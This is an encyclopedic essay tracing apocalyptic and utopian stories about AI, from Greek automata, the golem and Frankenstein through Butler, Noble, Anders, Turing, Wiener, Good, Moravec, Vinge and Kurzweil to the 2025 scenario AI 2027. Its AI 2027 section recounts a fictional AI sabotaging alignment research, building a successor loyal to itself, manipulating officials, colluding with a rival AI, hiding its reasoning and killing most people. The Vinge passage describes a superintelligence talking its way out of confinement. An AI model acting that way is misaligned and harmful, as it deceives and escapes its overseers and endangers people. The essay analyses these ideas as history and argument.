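# Apocalyptic and Utopian Narratives about Artificial Intelligence: Their History and Their Influence on Public Perception of AI Risk

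## What counts as an apocalyptic or utopian story about AI

Apocalyptic and utopian narratives about artificial intelligence (AI) are accounts of how thinking machines will end the human world or perfect it. The utopian promise is that advanced AI will end scarcity, disease, toil or death, and the extinction warning is that it could kill all or nearly all people. Novelists and film-makers tell these stories, and so do computer scientists, company executives and professional forecasters, who mean them as claims about the real future. Sometimes one person makes both the promise and the warning, and many texts contain both.

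Much of the vocabulary comes from the study of religion, and some of it changed meaning on the way.

### Two meanings of "apocalypse"

The Greek word *apokalypsis* means an unveiling. In ancient Jewish and Christian texts, an apocalypse is a revelation that a corrupt world will soon give way to a perfect one. The Book of Revelation, for example, describes mass slaughter but ends with a new heaven and a new earth. In ordinary speech, "apocalypse" now means only the catastrophe that ends the world, not the perfect world that follows.

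The word "apocalyptic" can describe opposite attitudes. Someone who looks forward to living for ever as software is apocalyptic only in the ancient sense, while someone who thinks AI will kill everybody, with nothing to follow, is apocalyptic only in the ordinary sense. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, uses "Apocalyptic AI" to mean the hope that intelligent machines will bring a new world in which uploaded human minds live for ever. A reader who takes his term in the ordinary sense will mistake evidence about hopeful people for evidence about frightened ones.

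Some neighbouring terms: a utopia is an imagined society free of the ills of the present one. Eschatology is doctrine about the last things, meaning how the present world ends and what follows. Millenarianism is belief in an imminent, collective and total transformation of life on earth, and it can be secular. (Some scholars draw a finer line. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, keeps "millenarianism" for a violent arrival of the new age and "millennialism" for a peaceful one.)

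Other terms come from the AI debate itself. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The singularity is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict the future. Mind uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer, supposedly preserving the person, though the copy may not be the same person. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so the term also covers the risk of a tyrant who can never be removed, even if everyone survives.

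Thelot's essay shows what goes wrong when the two senses of "apocalypse" are conflated. Thelot finds a six-stage plot in most millenarian scenarios: a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue, and utopia. AI fits this plot neatly. In the AI version, the human body is mortal, and AI will release us from it. First, though, jobs vanish and society convulses. A superintelligence with the wrong goals may then kill us all, unless some researcher solves "alignment", the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. After that come abundance and digital immortality.

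But different parts of this plot come from different people. The release from the body and the closing paradise come from enthusiasts such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The threat to survival comes largely from people who think the enthusiasts' project could kill us. Some people believe all six stages, but a person can fear the fourth without expecting the sixth. Thelot nevertheless infers from the likeness that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". That inference needs the further premise that claims with this shape are usually false. Thelot does point to Wikipedia's list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, which is some reason to ask anyone making a new prediction for more than confidence. But Thelot's own secular example of the plot is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second,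 and whether a real asteroid is coming depends on its orbit, not on whether the warning resembles an apocalyptic story.

### Narrative, forecast and argument

A *narrative* has events, agents and an ending. A *forecast* gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. An *argument* has premises and a conclusion. People test the three differently. A reader can find a narrative incoherent or implausible, but it is not a claim about the real future until somebody asserts that things will go that way. Anyone can score a forecast once the date has passed, though a single miss proves little against a forecaster who gave the event a 40 per cent chance. An argument doesn't need a date, and anyone who rejects it has to deny a premise or show that the conclusion does not follow.

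One text can be a prediction, an argument and a story at once, and readers can easily mistake criticism of one part for criticism of another. The argument can still hold if a predicted date is wrong. A gripping plot doesn't support the argument's premises, though it may well make them feel truer.

### A worked example: *AI 2027*

The best-known recent case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), which describes month by month how AI might outgrow human control. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He and his colleagues, whose nonprofit is the AI Futures Project, drew on trend lines, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write a story with one opening and two endings.

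The opening runs from mid-2025 to October 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems chiefly to speed up AI research, and each system helps build the next. A fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, is close behind. Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal it. Agent-3 automates programming. By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each a better AI researcher than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. The company now makes a year's algorithmic progress every week, and its staff can barely follow the work.

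Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning it has not adopted the goals in the company's written specification. The evidence is indirect. Copies of Agent-4 get *better* at some alignment research when testers add random noise to them, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. A joint company-government committee must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, knowing that DeepCent is two months behind.

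In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than the company. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to officials and encourages an arms race with China. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI replaces them both, but the actual deal is between the two systems. For a while, there are cures for most diseases, poverty is over and the Dow Jones index is above one million. In mid-2030 the new AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people now impede its expansion. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies, and *AI 2027* adds in a footnote that "arguably" only a few people actually died.

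In the "slowdown" ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share thoughts and brings in dozens of outside researchers. They question isolated copies, which contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. It then builds weaker systems that reason in plain English so that people can follow it, and works back up to an aligned superintelligence in April 2028. The branch ends with a world government and people settling the solar system.

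Neither ending quite follows the ancient plot, found in Revelation, in which paradise comes after catastrophe. In the race ending, paradise comes first and catastrophe follows, leaving an Earth covered in laboratories and datacentres that Kokotajlo and colleagues call "Agent-4's version of utopia". The slowdown ending is closer to the old sequence of trial, rescue and new age, but its paradise is qualified because a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials controls the superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the group's later work, describe the two endings as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power". Both could be existential catastrophes under the definition above.

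In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain, the leaked memo, the chemical spray that triggers the weapons and the 6–4 votes are narrative elements. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author, rewrote the material to make it engaging. The vote lets the same situation lead to two outcomes, and the scenario gives no odds for it. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the same branching point and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control, so the two endings are not equally weighted predictions. A commentator in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long worried about extinction, thinks only the race ending is realistic and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending.

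Kokotajlo and colleagues say their forecast aims for "predictive accuracy", and they include many checkable figures. In the race branch, an AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and beats the best humans at every cognitive task by December. They explain in a footnote that 2027 was their *mode*, the single most likely year. Their *medians*, the dates by which each thought the event had an even chance of having happened, ranged from 2028 to 2035. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably happen later.

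The whole sequence of events is far less probable than any one part of it. If ten independent details are each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 11 per cent. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through the details yields specific hypotheses, even if a particular one is unlikely. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Pinker (2026) treats the race ending as a forecast of doomsday. He is right that the group meant to predict, but it does not follow that they expect those weapons in that year.

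The forecasting parts can be checked against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they revised in July to about 75 per cent. For instance, they had expected AI to score 85 per cent on a standard test of software repair by mid-2025, and the best result was 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

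**The argument.** Underneath the plot is a piece of reasoning about why Agent-4 turns out as it does. Laid out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at hard tasks, and only in small part to be honest.
2. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process cannot tell honest answers from answers that merely look honest.
3. Training leaves a system with whatever goals and principles score best in training.
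4. Perfect honesty at all times does not score best.
5. Therefore Agent-4 ends up with goals and principles that differ from those in its specification.

The same reasoning would apply to any company that trained its systems the way OpenBrain does, whether in 2027 or 2040. It depends mostly on step 3, and Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that researchers have reached no consensus on what goals such systems would acquire.

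The conclusion also falls well short of extinction, which requires further premises: that the system's goals leave no room for people, that its makers either fail to notice this or notice and press on, and that it becomes too powerful to stop. In the slowdown ending, steps 1 to 5 still hold, but the makers notice and do not press on, and humanity survives. Whether makers would notice depends partly on how AI systems will reason, which is a guess. In the scenario, the systems stop reasoning in words and instead pass themselves long strings of numbers that people cannot read. If AI systems still reason in mostly faithful English when they automate AI research, Kokotajlo and colleagues write, misalignment will be much easier to spot and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

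The text is not a plan. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they hope that what they depict does not happen, and they decline to endorse even the slowdown as a roadmap. In July 2026 they separately recommended delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

### Three views of what these stories are

Geraci sees such writing as an inherited religious hope in scientific form. Other critics say these stories serve AI companies, because a product that might save or destroy the world sounds very valuable, and its makers sound like people governments must consult. Others say the extinction warnings are arguments and that readers should judge them by their premises, regardless of who first made them or who profits.

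These views can overlap, since a sound argument may have religious origins and may also make someone money. Evidence could settle more specific disagreements. Did the people who make these promises and warnings take them from religious sources, or arrive at similar-looking ideas independently? Have extinction warnings brought AI companies investment and favorable laws, or restrictions they would rather avoid? Do the premises about training and oversight hold for the systems that companies build? Do the stories change what the public believes and what legislators do, or mostly reach people who were already convinced?

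## Older stories about artificial beings and salvation through machines

Anyone who says that today's writers on AI inherited their stories has to specify which ones, because the older stories about artificial beings differ a good deal. Few of them follow the plot people often remember, in which someone makes a servant that turns on its maker. In a separate tradition, with mostly different authors, tools and machines restore paradise. Both traditions were old by 1964, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener put a golem in the title of a book about learning machines.

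### Made servants and what goes wrong

Greek myths described artificial beings by about 2,700 years ago, the classicist Adrienne Mayor told Stanford News (2019). The best known is Talos, a bronze giant who ran around Crete three times a day and threw stones at approaching ships. Talos never rebels, but an enemy exploits a flaw in his body. In the ancient accounts collected on the website Theoi, a single vein ran from his neck to his ankles, and a bronze stud held it shut. The sorceress Medea killed him, in one version by promising to make him immortal and then pulling out the stud. It isn't certain that anybody built him. *Talos, the bronze guardian*, in Ancient World Magazine, notes that the poet Apollonius made him the last of a bronze race of men.

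The Greeks also had a more hopeful version. As Mayor (2019) points out in *Gods and Robots*, Aristotle mentioned the labour-saving automata of the god Hephaestus when he discussed slavery. He wrote in the *Politics* that if tools could do their own work, masters would need no slaves. He was explaining why masters did need them, but the promise of an end to toil is recognisable in his argument.

Jewish tales of the golem, a clay figure that a scholar brings to life with holy words, come closer to the familiar plot. In the most famous one, which The Wilson Quarterly retells in *Ignorance and Bliss*, Rabbi Judah Loew of sixteenth-century Prague puts a slip of paper bearing God's name into the figure's mouth. The golem does his bidding all week, and on Friday evenings the rabbi removes the slip so that it can rest for the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets this routine task, and in the usual ending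 the golem runs wild until the rabbi pulls the slip out. Storytellers attached the tale to Rabbi Loew in print only in the nineteenth century. In a Polish version that Jakob Grimm published in 1808, the golem grows bigger every day until its maker can no longer reach the word on its forehead that keeps it alive. He tricks it into bending down and rubs out a letter, and the clay collapses on him and crushes him.

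The subtitle of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), *The Modern Prometheus*, suggests that Victor Frankenstein's fault is hubris in taking on a god's work. The events of the novel suggest neglect at least as much. Victor flees his creature as soon as it opens its eyes. It learns to speak and read by spying on a family, and it turns to murder only after people have repeatedly driven it away. If Victor's fault was hubris, he should never have made the creature, but if it was neglect, he should have brought it up. When the creature asks for a mate, Victor begins to make her, then tears her apart for fear that their children would be "a race of devils" and endanger the whole human species.

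Samuel Butler moved the danger from one monster to machinery in general. He had gone to New Zealand from England as a young man in 1859 and read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. His letter "Darwin Among the Machines" ran in a Christchurch newspaper on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius, as Taylor and Dorin recount in a paper on early ideas about machine evolution. Butler argued that people were breeding their own successors as rulers of the earth by improving machines from one generation to the next. In his account, machines could succeed man without being hostile, although the newsletter Pessimists Archive, in *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, summarises his successors as "hostile creatures". More and more people would spend their lives tending machines, until man was to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, well kept and possibly better off than before.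 Butler still called for war to the death against the machines, and added that if destroying them all was impossible, this proved the harm was already done.

In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a professor argues that it is safer to stop machines early than to judge them by what they are now. Conscious beings have had perhaps twenty million years to develop, he reasons, while machines have advanced greatly in only the last thousand. After a civil war, the Erewhonians destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, a cut-off they settle on after a long dispute over a mangle used by washerwomen. A rival scholar replies that machines are only extra limbs and therefore part of us. Some reviewers thought Butler was mocking Darwin. He denied this in a later preface, but it is still hard to say how much of the argument he meant.

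In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people die because they depend on a machine, not because it rebels. They live alone in underground rooms where a worldwide Machine supplies food, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. They have come to dread touching one another and to revere the instruction book. Their dependence has built up over generations in which each new convenience seemed reasonable to accept. By the time the Machine wears out, nobody alive understands the whole of it, and the apparatus that does the repairs needs repair itself. The music goes wrong, then the air and the light, and the people in the rooms die. Forster later described the story as a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's early utopias.

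Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) comes closest to the plot that people remember. It introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour, and its robots are mass-produced workers made of artificial flesh. The factory's manager, Domin, promises that they will make goods so cheap that poverty and drudgery will end. Instead, employers dismiss their workers, governments buy robot soldiers, and women stop having children. An idealist who pities the robots urges a company scientist to make some of them more like people, and the robots rise up and kill everybody but one builder. An audience can blame the owners, the governments or the idealist, and Čapek wrote in 1923 that his characters were each right in their own way. The play contains both the utopian promise and the extinction warning, and it ends with the last man sending out two robots in love as a new Adam and Eve. This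 is an apocalypse in roughly the ancient sense, except that the new world belongs to robots instead of people.

Critics who dismiss a modern extinction warning as "Frankenstein again" are usually thinking of a creation that revolts out of resentment or malice, as in later films such as *The Terminator*. In *AI 2027*, people come to depend on an AI that doesn't resent them, and then they get in its way. Butler and Forster are closer to this scenario than Shelley is, though a resemblance to Butler doesn't show that anyone took the idea from him.

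### Technology as a way back to paradise

The historian David Noble gave a bold account of the hopeful tradition in *The Religion of Technology* (1999; first published in 1997). He argued that Western Christians came to see technology as a means of salvation, and that this belief still drives engineers who think they have left religion behind. He wrote that he meant the link between technology and religion "literally and historically", not in the looser sense that people worship their gadgets (quoted in *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* on the blog The Frailest Thing).

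Noble's account begins with the Fall. God made Adam in his own image and gave him dominion over nature, and Adam's sin damaged both gifts. Augustine thought the useful arts helped sinful people but could not repair this damage. In the ninth century the philosopher John Scotus Erigena broke with this view. *Techno-Eschatology* (Gerrie, 2005) describes how Erigena reworked an old allegory about the liberal arts to include the "mechanical arts", the nearest medieval term for technology. Noble writes that these arts were now "man's links with the Divine, their cultivation a means of salvation".

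Later writers developed this idea and linked it to prophecy. In the twelfth century Hugh of St Victor, a canon in Paris, taught that practising the mechanical arts could help to restore humanity's likeness to God. In the same century the abbot Joachim of Fiore led people to expect a coming age of perfection. The Franciscan Roger Bacon combined the two ideas in the thirteenth century, arguing that inventions would both restore the divine likeness and prepare Christians to withstand the Antichrist. In the seventeenth century Francis Bacon held that the ultimate purpose of science was to recover the dominion Adam had lost. Noble traced the idea onward through the Freemasons and nineteenth-century America to nuclear weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and AI. In AI he found researchers who hoped to live for ever as software.

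The most thorough critic was the historian Keith Thomas, in *The New York Review of Books* (1998). He accepted that religion and science were close in earlier centuries but thought Noble had failed to show that religion drives modern technology. Part of the problem is that the book uses "religion of technology" in at least five senses, by Thomas's count, from preparing the world for Christ's return to the secular idea that inventions make life easier. A definition that broad makes the thesis hard to disprove, because almost any inventor would count as a believer.

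Thomas also thought that Noble mistook metaphors for beliefs. When a founder of the project to map human genes spoke of a "vision of the grail", Noble took the phrase as a sign of medieval Christianity. Thomas observed that, by the same method, the names of the Mercury and Apollo missions would prove the power of the ancient gods. Noble also quoted devout astronauts without establishing what share of their colleagues were devout, and he conceded that most of the researchers on artificial life and intelligence "were professed agnostics or atheists". That concession doesn't refute his thesis, because a person can absorb a hope from a religious culture without believing in God. But Noble still needed to show how the hope passed from Joachim to an atheist programmer, and he mostly didn't.

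Another objection is that Noble reversed cause and effect. Michael Barnes, a scholar of religion who reviewed the book for Metanexus, suspected that people wanted better tools anyway and that in a Christian society they found Christian reasons for them. He noted that horse collars, windmills and new glass-making techniques came before Joachim. But Noble's story starts with Erigena, about three centuries before Joachim, so these dates are weaker evidence than Barnes supposed. Still, *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, In Trust's summary of the book, suggests that the horse collar and the iron plough may have prompted the change in theology, which is close to Barnes's view.

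Gerrie praised Noble's research but called the result a partial sampling, because it says little about Christians who were wary of technology or about the doctrine of original sin, which counts against any hope of perfecting ourselves. In the *Canadian Journal of Communication*, Felix Stalder complained that Noble treated all strands of Christianity as equal and ignored Max Weber, the sociologist who had traced how different kinds of Protestantism affected economic life differently.

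In *Of God and the Machine*, a more sympathetic reviewer for the *Los Angeles Times* thought Noble had partly explained why Europe overtook the rest of the world in technology. But the reviewer also reckoned that China was well ahead around the year 1000, without the Christian story of Adam. Thomas made a similar point about Japanese inventiveness and the Soviet space programme, and doubted that Francis Bacon's Puritan followers achieved more in practice than scientists in France or the Netherlands who expected no millennium. The evidence that religious hope drove technology is therefore weak. There is much better evidence that some influential Christians described invention as a way back to paradise and left later writers a vocabulary for doing the same, and this smaller claim is the one that matters for a history of stories about machines.

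The historian David Nye's *American Technological Sublime* (1994) gives a more secular account, focused on the United States. Philosophers had described the sublime as the mixture of awe and terror that people feel before a mountain or a storm, and Nye traced how Americans came to feel it before railways, great bridges, dams and electric light. Crowds attended the openings of such works and came away proud of the nation. Nye mainly studied the feelings of spectators rather than the beliefs of inventors, which were Noble's subject, so his argument does not depend on showing that anyone was thinking about Adam.

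In *America as Second Creation* (2003), Nye examined the stories white Americans told about settlement. In these stories, pioneers enter a region, wrongly portrayed as empty, with a new technology such as the axe, the mill, the railway or the irrigation dam. They transform the land and prosper, and the result seems to finish what God or nature had begun, making it a "second creation". Nye compared these stories with the counter-narratives of Native Americans who lost their land, and of others who saw ruined rivers and forests where the settlers saw improvement. The official version could leave such people out because it credited the transformation to technology and presented the outcome as natural.

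A few Americans explicitly promised paradise through machines. In 1833, John Adolphus Etzler, a German immigrant, published *The Paradise Within the Reach of All Men, Without Labour*, which set out to show how machines powered by wind, tide and sunlight could create this paradise within ten years. Henry David Thoreau reviewed the book in 1843 and complained that Etzler cared too much about comfort and too little about reforming people. Etzler used a religious term for his goal, but he based his argument on calculations of the power available from wind and water, which readers could check regardless of their religious beliefs.

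### The bomb and the limits of imagination

Nye thought the atomic bomb broke the American pattern. Immanuel Kant had held that people can enjoy the sublime only from somewhere safe, and a nuclear war leaves nowhere safe. The bomb also changed the status of stories about the end of the world, because governments now owned machines that might cause it.

Günther Anders, a German-born philosopher who had fled the Nazis, made this his main subject. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), usually translated as *The Obsolescence of Man*, he described a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. A person can picture and grieve over one death, or perhaps ten. Nobody can do the same for a million deaths, yet pressing a button can cause them. Our power to produce has grown almost without limit, while imagination and feeling have stayed roughly where they were. Anders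 argued that this leaves people blind to the apocalypse. They stay calm because the danger is too big to take in, not because they have examined it and found it small. He later called his contemporaries inverted utopians because they make things whose effects they cannot imagine, whereas utopians imagine a world they cannot make.

Anders also saw that the bomb separated the two meanings of "apocalypse". Nuclear war would be an apocalypse without a kingdom, bringing neither the new world of the old prophecies nor the just society that revolutionaries had expected. Noble, by contrast, did not distinguish between the two meanings. Thomas objected that Noble labelled any fear of nuclear annihilation "apocalyptic", however rational.

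The gap is a reason not to take public calm as evidence of safety, but it can't show that a particular danger is real. Anders didn't need it to show that the bomb was dangerous, because Hiroshima had already shown that. Anyone who applies his argument to a machine that nobody has built yet needs separate evidence that the machine would be dangerous.

### Turing's Butler and Wiener's golem

Two authors may tell similar stories because one read the other, because both read a third, or because both were thinking about the same problem. Similarity alone doesn't show which of these happened. The best evidence of influence is that the later author names the earlier one, though even that doesn't show what the later author borrowed.

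Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, openly drew on Butler's *Erewhon*. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he said that once machines could think they would soon outstrip us, and that we should eventually expect them to take control as they do in the novel. His best-known paper, from 1950, also lists Butler's chapters on machines among its references, and his mother remembered that he was particularly fond of the novel in his late teens.

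In Butler's account, machines improve because people keep selecting and rebuilding them, whereas Turing expected them to learn from their own experience, sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and never die. He did not want to destroy them. He expected resistance from intellectuals afraid for their jobs, and thought these people would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He enjoyed teasing intellectuals, so it is hard to know how seriously he meant the prediction. But in another broadcast that year he said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and was "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

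Turing's case also shows how easily religious belief can be read into a writer's words. The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer, summarizing Noble's evidence, says Turing affirmed that people who build thinking machines are instruments of God's will, "providing mansions for the souls He creates". The line comes from Turing's 1950 paper, where he answers the objection that only beings with immortal souls can think. He had just written that he could accept no part of that view and was replying in its own terms for the sake of argument, so the line is very weak evidence of what he hoped for.

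Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), called the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem" in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). According to Stalder, Noble noted that Wiener and two other pioneers, John von Neumann and Marvin Minsky, all thought they were descended from Rabbi Loew, the golem's creator in the legend. This shows that they knew the legend, but not that any of them took up computing because of it.

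Wiener says little about the golem in the book itself. He mentions Rabbi Loew in passing, as a man whose magic might have got him into trouble with the Inquisition if he had lacked a powerful patron, and returns to the golem on the last page to explain his title. His theme there is creation, with God making man, man making machines, and machines perhaps making other machines. He never tells the story of the forgotten Sabbath. A reviewer for The Harvard Crimson noted in May 1964 that religion was secondary for Wiener, whose main concern was the practical problem of living with machines.

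Wiener draws his warning from other tales. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot remember how to stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish on a magic paw for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at his factory. In both stories, the harm comes from literal obedience to a badly chosen order. Wiener expected learning machines to follow orders just as literally. A machine set to win a war game would pursue whatever its programmers defined as victory, even if that meant exterminating their own side, unless the definition included their side's survival. He suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were already toying with the idea of letting such machines decide when to launch their nuclear weapons.

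Wiener also made an argument that doesn't depend on the tales. He argued that people normally get what they want by feedback: they take a step, compare the result with their goal, and correct course. If nobody can inspect a machine until it has reached its goal, nobody can correct it along the way, so its designers would have to foresee every difficulty. Fail-safe devices are little help, because engineers can build them only against dangers that somebody has already recognised, and a remote threat of human extermination may go unnoticed until it is upon us. Wiener also criticised the utopian promise, and told readers not to expect "a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance. He wrote that he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could grab when he saw a tree coming.

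## How promises of paradise and warnings of extinction entered writing about AI

In May 1964, the year Wiener's book on the golem appeared, the statistician I. J. Good finished revising a paper on thinking machines, according to his note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good had worked on German codes with Turing during the war. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the paper's main idea to something Good wrote in 1959. The paper came out in 1965 as "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", and many of the writers who later promised paradise or warned of extinction quoted it or rebuilt its argument.

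### A last invention, on one condition

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

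Good's condition that the machine be docile already contains much of the later extinction warning. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that Good didn't expect people to work out how to control the machine, because the machine would have to tell them. A machine that wasn't docile could refuse or lie. Barrat also complains that writers usually leave the condition out, and organism.earth's quotation page, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, ends the passage just before it, leaving only the promise.

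Writers often omit the paper's opening sentence too: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good wrote this during the Cold War, and Barrat thinks he hoped that better minds would solve problems that people were failing to solve. In 1998, aged 82, Good wrote in biographical notes for an award that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover, and he called them lemmings. Nobody read the notes aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant after Good died, so this change of mind can have had little effect on the warnings that others published in the meantime.

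Good's reasoning has a gap that matters to both stories. He guessed that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the price, but he didn't show that each improvement would make the next one easy enough to keep the explosion going. If each new machine improved on the last by half as much as before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the improvement would never stop, but the total would never pass about 21 per cent.

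### Moravec's heirs and Vinge's wall

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec predicted when machines would reach human level by estimating how much computing power they would need. He estimated that the human visual system handles ten images a second and applies about a thousand simple operations to each, or 10,000 operations a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million-pixel image, so it was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec thought that electronics could close a gap of about a million in ten years. His focus on computing power was unorthodox. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that his adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs instead.

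Moravec argued that if software kept pace, machines would think as well as people by about 1988. People would then have the machines improve their own design, as in Good's loop, and "homo sapiens will simply be outclassed", however benevolent the machines were. He also argued from economics that because robots are cheaper to keep in space than people, a space colony with more robots and fewer people would grow faster. Over time the proportion of people would approach zero.

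He meant this as good news. Since we all die anyway, he wrote, we should be happy to see our culture outlive us. Anyone who wanted to survive with it could have their mind moved into a computer. In the operation he imagined, a robot surgeon simulates the patient's brain about a hundred neurons at a time, lets the patient press a button to compare each simulation with the original neurons, and then removes those neurons. Backup copies would make death "virtually meaningless". But people would also trade memories and skills until they lost their individuality and became a single "community mind".

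*Mind Children* (1988) brought these ideas to a wider audience. In it, Moravec revised his forecast, expecting hardware equal to the brain in a supercomputer by 2010 and in a personal computer by 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected such hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s. Moravec welcomed the future he described, but in 1991 Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts festival, called his outlook a "horror scenario" of a society that would work very well without us.

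Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, quoted Good's passage with its condition intact in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He also cited *Mind Children* for the steady progress in hardware on which he largely based his own forecast. He told a symposium sponsored by NASA that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. That period has not yet ended, and the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues falls within it.

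Vinge described four routes to the singularity: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain. He said that science-fiction writers were the first to notice it coming, because they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence: such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He also thought that locking it up would not work. He asked readers to imagine that they were prisoners whose jailers thought a million times more slowly. One day for the jailers would be more than 2,700 years for the prisoners, which is plenty of time to think of helpful advice that would also set them free. Laws against building the machine, he argued, would only ensure that someone else built it first.

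Vinge considered physical extinction possible but wasn't sure it was the worst outcome. The best outcome he could describe worried him as well. A mind that lived for ever without growing would eventually repeat itself like a tape loop, while one that kept growing might come to feel little kinship with the person it had once been. He wrote that this future fitted many of our happiest dreams but, seen another way, looked a lot like his worst case. He had hoped that enhancing people would prove clearly safer than building AI, but he concluded only that it might give us more options.

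Enthusiasts took up the essay anyway. Moravec's own web pages host a version called *Technological Singularity*, and a site devoted to Kurzweil's writings has republished it as *What is the Singularity?*

### A utopia that alarmed its reader

Kurzweil gave the hopeful story a detailed timetable. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a $1,000 computer would have about the computing capacity of a human brain by 2019, and that there would be no clear distinction between people and computers by 2099. He based this on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that progress is exponential because each technical advance helps to produce the next.

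Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 and got a partial draft of the book from him. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his unease to that day. He had heard talk of thinking robots before and considered it science fiction, but now he was hearing it from an inventor he respected. He felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

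The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled Bill Joy most described two futures. In one, people hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until switching them off would be suicide. In the other, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anybody else. Readers learn only on the next page that the passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but still found some merit in his reasoning.

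Joy then found a similar scenario in *Robot*, a later book by Moravec, and called it a "textbook dystopia". Moravec compared humans to the South American marsupials that died out after northern mammals crossed the isthmus of Panama. He argued that robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until biological people could not afford to live, though governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots.

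Joy had a similar surprise with *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler's book on building things atom by atom. He remembered it as a calming vision of abundance, but when he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how much of its long section on dangers he had forgotten. As with Good's sentence, the text contained a warning that the reader forgot.

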